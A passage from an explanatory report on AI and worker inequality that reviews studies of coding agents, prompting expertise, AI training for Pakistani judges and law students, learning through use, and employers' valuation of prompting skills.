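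Dan should therefore lose less and less from not knowing prompting tricks, but he will still lose from not knowing what the company wants or which facts matter. None of these tests used prompts from workers of differing skill, so they don't measure the size of either loss.

### Giving an agent a whole job

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps after one instruction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read a user's files, write code, run it and fix the errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

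The researchers had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had four exchanges, and the agent took about ten actions per prompt.

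Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely the user framed their directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Because the rating applies only to the task, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can specify the rules a bookkeeping script must follow and spots the case the script gets wrong.

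This accountant knows the subject but can't code, and she may not know any prompting techniques either. Her directions are precise because she knows the accounts. A programmer who has read every prompting guide could write the script unaided but would not know which rules to put in it. The accountant is good at the part of prompting that involves stating the goal and supplying context.

Anthropic's strictest measure of success required both that the user achieved their goal and that there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. The table compares sessions of the same kind, on the same subject, in the same month and with a similar estimated value.

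| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference lies between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. A background in software mattered less. The researchers inferred users' occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software workers. Both software workers and others improved over the seven months, but the gap between them stayed the same.

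These figures are weaker evidence that good direction improves agents' results than they appear, because Anthropic had Claude rate both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and the tests then provide the hard evidence that the success measure requires. When a session goes badly, the agent may have to correct the user more often, which makes the user look like a novice. Some of the link between expertise and success may come from this overlap.

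Agents also seem to do more per request for experts, though the gap is much smaller after accounting for the kind of work and other differences. In the raw figures, an expert's prompt set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, against five actions and 600 words for a novice's. After the researchers adjusted for those differences, each step up the scale added 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more words, which amounts to about 40 percent more actions and 60 percent more words over the four steps from novice to expert.

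The study also doesn't show that experts gain more from the agent, because it has no sessions without one. Without the agent, an accountant might have finished the job with a spreadsheet, while a novice might have got nowhere. A novice who goes from never succeeding to succeeding 15 percent of the time could have gained more than an expert who goes from 25 to 33 percent. The gap in success rates is consistent with weaker prompting eroding novices' gains, but it can't establish that those gains are smaller than experts'.

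*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, found a similar divide in who tried these agents, which developers run by typing commands. Junior engineers were less likely than mid-level ones to try Copilot CLI, and senior engineers were more likely. In the earlier experiments with Copilot's code suggestions, juniors had adopted the tool faster. One developer thought agents suited senior people, who can divide work into pieces and review the results, and doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", would use them as well. Asking takes time even for senior engineers, one of whom said that a coding assignment often needed five to ten clarifying prompts, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes.

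Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a reason the human part of the work may become more valuable. They followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The gains in finished software were much smaller. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use didn't rise.

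Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. Suppose that finished output depends equally on coding, which AI speeds up by 180 percent, and on human direction and review, which it doesn't speed up. At that elasticity, output rises by only 24 percent. Without AI, someone who codes as well as a colleague but is 20 percent better at directing and reviewing would produce 8 percent more. When both use AI, that lead grows to 19 percent. If Ruth is better than Dan at directing and reviewing, agents could widen her lead even if they help him a great deal.

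### Experienced developers and beginners

The largest study of developers' own code found that experienced developers gained more from AI even before agents became common. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2026) trained a program to recognise Python code written by AI and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The data run from 2019 to the end of 2024, when AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States.

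To estimate the effect on output, they compared each American developer with the same developer in other quarters and removed trends that affected everyone. A developer who went from no AI to 29 percent AI code made 3.6 percent more commits. Senior developers made 6.2 percent more, and early-career developers had no significant gain. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced. The less experienced developers used AI more but gained less per use, the reverse of the pattern among less-educated workers in the surveys of AI use.

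"Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti says in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. This overstates the evidence, because an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero may still be a modest gain. The comparison also doesn't rely on random assignment. If senior developers use more AI in the quarters when they start new projects, they would make more commits then even without it. Commits, like pull requests, also don't measure code quality. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes, which would be a difference in judging rather than in asking.

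In the company experiments by Cui and colleagues, which did assign access at random, less experienced developers gained more. Different settings may explain the disagreement. A junior at Microsoft gets defined tasks and has colleagues who review the code, while a newcomer to open-source software often has to decide alone what to work on. If so, employers can supply some of the direction that beginners lack.

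Experience doesn't guarantee a gain either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, previously found that experienced open-source developers took 20 percent longer on tasks with AI tools from early 2025. It began a new experiment with better tools in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR considers the new results unreliable, since they understate the speedup from AI if the developers who benefit most stay away.

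A newer experiment may help to separate these kinds of skill. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to measure six traits of developers, including coding knowledge, career experience and expertise with AI, before giving them tasks with different tiers of AI. They will test whether the benefit of AI grows with each trait. They will also give some requirements as an interview transcript, so that developers have to work out what the client wants. If better models make asking matter less, expertise with AI should predict less of the benefit in the higher tiers.

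### A gap that narrows and then widens

Even if better models removed every difference in prompting, the gap between Ruth and Dan could still grow. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show how with an economic model in which each job has two tasks. In its simplest version, a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks. AI can do one of the tasks, and workers hand it over when the AI is better at it than they are.

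Suppose Ruth's skill is 4 at writing letters and deciding claims, and Dan's is 1 at both. She produces 4 and he produces 1. The company then gives them an AI that writes letters but can't decide claims.

| The AI's skill at writing | Ruth's output | Dan's output | Gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |

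At first, only Dan uses the AI, because Ruth writes at least as well as it does, and he catches up. Once the AI writes better than Ruth, she uses it too. From then on their letters are equally good, but Ruth produces more because she is better at deciding claims, so each improvement in the letters adds more to her output. The same experiment would have found leveling with an early model and reversal with a later one. In proportion, though, Dan keeps his gain. Without AI, Ruth produces four times as much as he does, and in every later row she produces twice as much.

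The order can also differ. Suppose Ruth has a skill of 16 at deciding claims and 1 at writing, while Dan has 1 at deciding and 4 at writing. Ruth produces 4 and Dan produces 2. An AI that writes at 4 doubles Ruth's output to 8 and does nothing for Dan, so the gap immediately grows from 2 to 6. If the AI instead took over deciding claims, Dan would catch up with Ruth and then overtake her as the AI improved.

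The answer depends on whether the people who are good at one task are also good at the other. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal test scores among 1,618 American workers, and no industry or occupation where it was negative. They suggest this is why AI narrowed gaps in seven of the ten experiments they list, since the AI in most of them was better than the weakest workers but not the best. They write in the 2026 version of their paper that inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves in many of the cases they study.

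Within a single company, the correlation may be weaker or even negative. A firm that hires people of similar overall ability tends to have some who write well but decide poorly and others who do the reverse. The model also assumes that workers know when the AI is better than they are, but the consultants who trusted GPT-4 with the misleading spreadsheet did not.

Benzell and Myers don't include prompting, but it is easy to add. Suppose Dan's vague requests get him only three quarters of the AI's writing skill. With an AI at 9, he then produces 2.6 instead of 3, and the gap between him and Ruth is 3.4. Now the company buys a model that writes at 16 and works as well from Dan's requests as from Ruth's. The gap still grows to 4, because Ruth is better at deciding claims. It would close only if the AI also became good at deciding. If the AI had a skill of 16 at both tasks, Ruth and Dan would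 both produce 16, and they would differ only in work the AI can't do, such as calming the 84-year-old customer on the phone.

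## Whether the skill can be taught

An insurance company that doesn't want to wait for a better model could send Dan on a course. If a few hours of lessons made him as good with the chatbot as Ruth, weak prompting would be cheap to fix.

A course can get Dan to use the chatbot more often or help him get more out of each use. Suppose he starts out using it half as often as Ruth and is also worse at asking it questions and checking its answers. As in the earlier example, he gains 6 cases a week and she gains 4, leaving a gap of 18 cases between them.

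| What the course changes | Dan's gain | Gap with AI | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 18 | 0.90 |
| He asks and checks as well as Ruth | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 16 | 0.80 |
| He uses it as often as Ruth | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 8 | 0.40 |

With these numbers, a course that only gets Dan to use the chatbot more often helps him more than one that only improves his prompts. The table also assumes that Ruth does not take the course. If she does, and both double their use, she gains 4 cases and he gains 6, so the gap shrinks only from 18 to 16. Training therefore closes the gap only if weaker workers gain clearly more from it than stronger ones.

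### Nine hours of lessons for judges

The largest trial of training took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the software searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, so the judge doesn't have to find the relevant law or paste it in. Hidden instructions set out the model's role as an assistant to a Pakistani judge.

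The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, into three groups. One group got JudgeGPT and a course on using it for court work, with six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks. In the course assignments, the judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the sources. A second group got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, which covered research tools, machine learning and bias but not how to use JudgeGPT. The control group took the general course without access to JudgeGPT.

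| Group | Judges | Extra logins | Extra prompts | Use AI for court work at least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and specific course | 1,197 | 56 | 212 | about 68% |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 | about 60% |
| General course only | 182 | – | – | 55% |

Mehmood and colleagues report that the specific course increased use fourfold over the general one. The logins and prompts in the table imply a larger ratio, probably because most judges on the specific course received JudgeGPT months before anyone on the general course and so had longer to use it. After the same 40 weeks, judges from the specific course had sent more than 200 prompts each, and judges from the general course fewer than 50.

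Some of those prompts were homework, because the specific course included five assignments that required AI. But the lectures ended after three weeks and the difference kept growing for months, so homework can't explain most of it.

The course changed judges' use of AI in general much less than their use of JudgeGPT. By the follow-up survey, more than half of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used some kind of generative AI, presumably public chatbots, at least once or twice a week. The specific course raised that share by 13 percentage points. The general course with access raised it by about 5 points, and the difference between the two courses could be due to chance.

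Judges who had the tool without the specific lessons rarely logged in, but a lack of enthusiasm doesn't seem to have been the reason. Their support for using AI in court rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, as much as it did among judges who took the specific course.

The specific course also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, which the lecturers had described as especially likely to produce invented answers. A judge can check an edited paragraph by reading it, but has to do research to check an answer about an unfamiliar point of law. The judges may therefore have got more out of each use by choosing tasks in which errors are easier to spot, without getting any better at spotting them.

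### What the court records can show

To test whether courts resolved more cases, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges assigned to the specific course in March 2024, because official records of resolved cases exist only for whole districts. In the median district, this share was about 20 percent. The estimates imply that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have with no trained judges, an increase equal to 6.3 percent of the average of about 29,200. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

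These records end in December 2024, and the judges who had JudgeGPT with only the general course did not start until February 2025. The 6.3 percent is therefore an estimate for the tool and the lessons together, and nobody yet knows how many more cases a judge resolves with the tool alone.

The comparison between districts is also less random than the comparison between judges. A lottery decided which volunteers took the course first, but a district's share of trained judges also depends on how many volunteered. Districts with more volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with many trained judges looked similar to the others beforehand and had no clearly different trend.

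The size of the effect is harder to accept. Judges in the study said they decided about 115 cases a month, or 1,380 a year, so an average district has about 21 judges' worth of work. A fifth of that is about four judges. If those four accounted for all 1,848 extra cases, each resolved well over 400 more cases that year, almost a third more than usual, while sending around 200 prompts. That is about two extra cases per prompt, although most prompts only asked the model to explain a point of law or procedure. Trained judges may have worked differently in other ways or helped their colleagues, but the estimate probably also reflects something unrelated to JudgeGPT.

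### Ten minutes before a law exam

Chen and Bao (2026) found in *Training for Technology* that a much shorter lesson also increased AI use. They gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some students worked without AI, some could choose to use a language model, and the rest had the same choice after about ten minutes of training.

Only 26 percent of the students given the model without training used it, compared with 41 percent of those who also received training. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, or roughly a third of a letter grade. Untrained students with access got no better grades than students without access, and they wrote shorter answers. In both this exam and the Pakistani courts, people who received a tool without training mostly did not use it.

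Chen and Bao tried to estimate whether the lesson worked by persuading more students to use the model or by making users better at it. Their best estimates favour the first explanation, with wide uncertainty, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole 0.27-point difference in grades. The lesson raised the share of users by 15 percentage points, or about eight students in a group of about 55. If only those extra users benefited, they must have gained an average of 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, nearly two full letter grades. So the lesson probably also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or else chance made the difference in grades look bigger than it was.

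Some direct evidence suggests that lessons can improve people's prompts. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in an introductory programming course at a large North American university. Students received one of four kinds of instruction, from a brief reminder to an exercise in which they wrote a prompt and got automated feedback. Brief instruction improved their ability to write prompts that help them learn. However, Dan's employer mainly cares about the finished letters, not how much Dan learns from writing them.

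### A rigid procedure and a friendlier lesson

The content of the training may matter as much as its length. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the assistant that everyone in the experiment could use.

In the first task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan in a video meeting and have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

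The pairs assigned this procedure did much worse. Their plans scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the other pairs. Only 71 of the 97 pairs handed in a plan, compared with 93 of 97 in the other group. Of the 62 pairs who followed the procedure's assignment, handed in a plan and described how they had worked, 23 had been unable to meet. But even the pairs who met and used Copilot together scored lower than those who worked freely.

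A language model graded the plans and tended to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length removes a third of the difference between the groups. The groups also worked at different times of day, with everyone who worked freely taking part in the morning and everyone with the procedure in the afternoon. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the whole 0.81 SD difference, because earlier research puts the effect of time of day at about 0.2 to 0.3 SD.

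For the second task, each employee worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. Beforehand, the morning group had an ordinary lesson on Copilot's features and basic prompts, while the afternoon group learned to treat AI as a thought partner, like a smart intern who needs context and feedback over several rounds.

Of those who handed in a response, 77 percent of the thought-partner group got full marks, compared with 62 percent of the group that had the ordinary lesson. Farach and colleagues had planned to compare the average scores, which were 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They decided to compare the share of full marks after seeing that 68 percent of all responses had the maximum score.

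The larger problem is that fewer people in the thought-partner group handed in a response, 87 of 194 compared with 123 of 194 in the other group. Counting everyone assigned to a group, 67 people (35 percent) wrote a full-mark response after the thought-partner lesson and 76 (39 percent) after the ordinary one. The advantage may therefore exist only because the people who were struggling had dropped out, some of them perhaps frustrated by the first task.

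The experiment provides fairly good evidence that a company can make things worse by dictating how staff work with AI, and weak evidence that a thought-partner lesson works better than an ordinary one. Every participant got some training, so the experiment can't show whether either lesson is better than none.

### Whether a course helps weaker workers most

None of these trials shows that Dan would gain more from a course than Ruth. Mehmood and colleagues report separate results for each province but not for newer and more experienced judges, or for slower and faster ones. They asked judges about their experience and monthly caseload before the trial, so they could still compare these groups' logins and prompts. Farach and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their training depended on people's previous experience with AI, but experience with AI is different from skill at the job.

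A small law school experiment from 2023 tested GPT-4 and training in prompting together, so it can't show what the training added. According to Duncan, in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, 48 students at the University of Minnesota sat one exam without AI and another with GPT-4 after they had all been trained in prompting. Lower-performing students improved by 45 percent, while the scores of those at the top of the class fell by 20 percent. Because the comparison is with an earlier exam, some of the change could also be regression to the mean.

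Small trials can hardly detect whether a lesson helps weaker students more than stronger ones. About 110 of Chen and Bao's students had access to the model. Comparing the stronger and weaker halves of that group would have a good chance of showing a difference only if the lesson helped one half by about 1 SD more than the other. The best hint that weak users gain most still comes from Anand and Idan, who gave novices a list of topics that was closer to a study guide than a lesson in prompting.

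### Learning by using it

Dan might not need a course if he gets better by using the chatbot. In *Learning curves* (2026), Anthropic looked for such learning in Claude conversations from one week of February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 10 percent (roughly 5 percentage points) higher than newer users'.

Experienced users may bring easier or more suitable requests. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, such as financial modelling of a particular company, the gap between experienced and newer users fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after also accounting for the model, the type of use and the user's country. Experienced users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned how to get what they want.

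People who signed up early are unlikely to be typical. For each year since a user had joined, their prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand. A year of chatting is unlikely to teach anyone that much, so early users were probably better educated, or doing more technical work, from the start.

People who got little out of Claude may also have left, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 70 percent of their conversations and the other half in 50 percent, and nobody improves. If half of the less successful group leaves within six months, the remaining 75 people succeed 63.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 60 percent for a new group with the original mix. The departures alone would produce a gap of 3.3 points, about the size of the one Anthropic found.

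Success was again Claude's own judgment, and a clearly stated goal makes success easier to recognise, which may flatter experienced users.

To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first conversation and keep those who give up in the sample. The older Dutch tests of internet skills give a reason to doubt that people learn to prompt well through use. In those tests, people with more years online were better at operating a browser but no better at finding and judging information.

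Even if practice accounted for all 4 points, its effect would be modest. In a separate Anthropic analysis of Claude Code sessions, people with at least a working knowledge of the subject were about 14 points more likely than novices to succeed at least partly. The two measures come from different products and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Dan would gain more from learning about insurance than from six months of practice with the chatbot.

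Practice may also improve some skills more than others. In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) checked 9,830 conversations from one week in January for 11 behaviours that it considers signs of skilled use, such as stating the goal, giving examples and questioning the model's reasoning. Conversations in which people refined the answer over several rounds contained about 2.7 of the other behaviours on average, compared with 1.3 in conversations without such refinement. Some of that difference arises because longer conversations offer more opportunities for these behaviours.

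When Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, users gave better directions. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have checked the work elsewhere, for instance by running the code. If they didn't, good prompting went together with less careful judging, which also seems to have happened to the consultants who saw an overview of prompting.

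These figures cover a single week and don't compare new users with experienced ones, so they can't show whether people pick up either skill through use. Anthropic plans to make that comparison later.

If people get better at prompting by using AI, those who already use it most will benefit most. That may help newcomers, but it could put workers without a degree further behind.

### Putting the prompt into the tool

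Instead of teaching Dan to prompt, his company could buy software that writes the prompts for him. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials checked by experts, supports this approach, though mostly by reinterpreting the experiments with support agents, consultants and Kenyan business owners. It also cites a study of e-commerce sales agents in which inexperienced staff gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced staff.

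Judges who received JudgeGPT with only the general course hardly used it, even though the chatbot's design removed much of the work of prompting. Better design can raise the gain from each use, but people still have to open the program and think of something to ask.

Software that suggests replies without being asked also removes that step. It suits work like Dan's, where many cases resemble earlier ones and the company has records of how its best staff handled them. The software company in the study of support agents still gave its staff three hours of training before they could use the assistant, and nobody has tested how much that training contributed.

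The choice between a course and a tool also depends on how many people need help and how long they stay. Suppose, using invented figures, that connecting the chatbot to the claims system costs $100,000 and that a course costs $500 per person, including working time. The two cost the same for 200 employees. If half of the staff leave every year, the company has to keep paying to train their replacements, while the tool needs only maintenance. For a small firm with varied work and little turnover, the course may be the better choice. A tool that gives wrong advice would also mislead every clerk at once.

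How long a course stays useful will also depend on what it teaches. Lessons in prompting tricks may soon be out of date, because stronger models need them less. The judges learned which tasks were suitable and how to check the sources, and those lessons should still apply when the model changes. Giving Dan a template that lists what every request about a claim should include would fall between the two approaches, because he would have less to work out himself but would also learn which facts matter.

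A trial could compare the options by giving half of the clerks in a department an ordinary chatbot and the other half one that opens the customer's file automatically, then randomly choosing some clerks in each half to take the same short course. If the course helped new clerks with the ordinary chatbot but added little for those with the connected one, the company could skip the course for clerks with the connected one. If it helped both groups, some of its benefit would have to come from something other than supplying context, such as more frequent use of the chatbot or better checking of its answers.

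### What employers would pay for it

If prompting were a scarce and valuable skill, employers should be willing to pay for it. In *The Value of Prompting Skills*, Fleck, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked people who make hiring decisions in German firms to choose between invented job applicants. They separately varied the applicants' prompting skills, social skills, gaps in occupational skills, gender and expected salary to estimate how much each affected the choice.

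Prompting skills raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 4 percent, and by 9 percent in large firms and in firms that had adopted AI or planned to. For these skills, employers would pay about 2 percent above the average salary of a skilled worker in their firm, much less than they would for the right occupational skills or strong social skills.

Good prompting partly made up for weak or middling social skills, but not for gaps in occupational skills. Fleck and colleagues conclude that employers are adding prompting to the skills they want rather than accepting it as a substitute for others.

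The employers were choosing between imaginary people, so their choices show what they believe prompting skill is worth, not what it is worth on the job. Employers may undervalue a skill they have little experience of, which would explain why firms that use AI value it more. If other firms come to value it as much, a certificate in prompting might help Dan against an applicant who knows as much about insurance as he does, but it would do little for him against Ruth.
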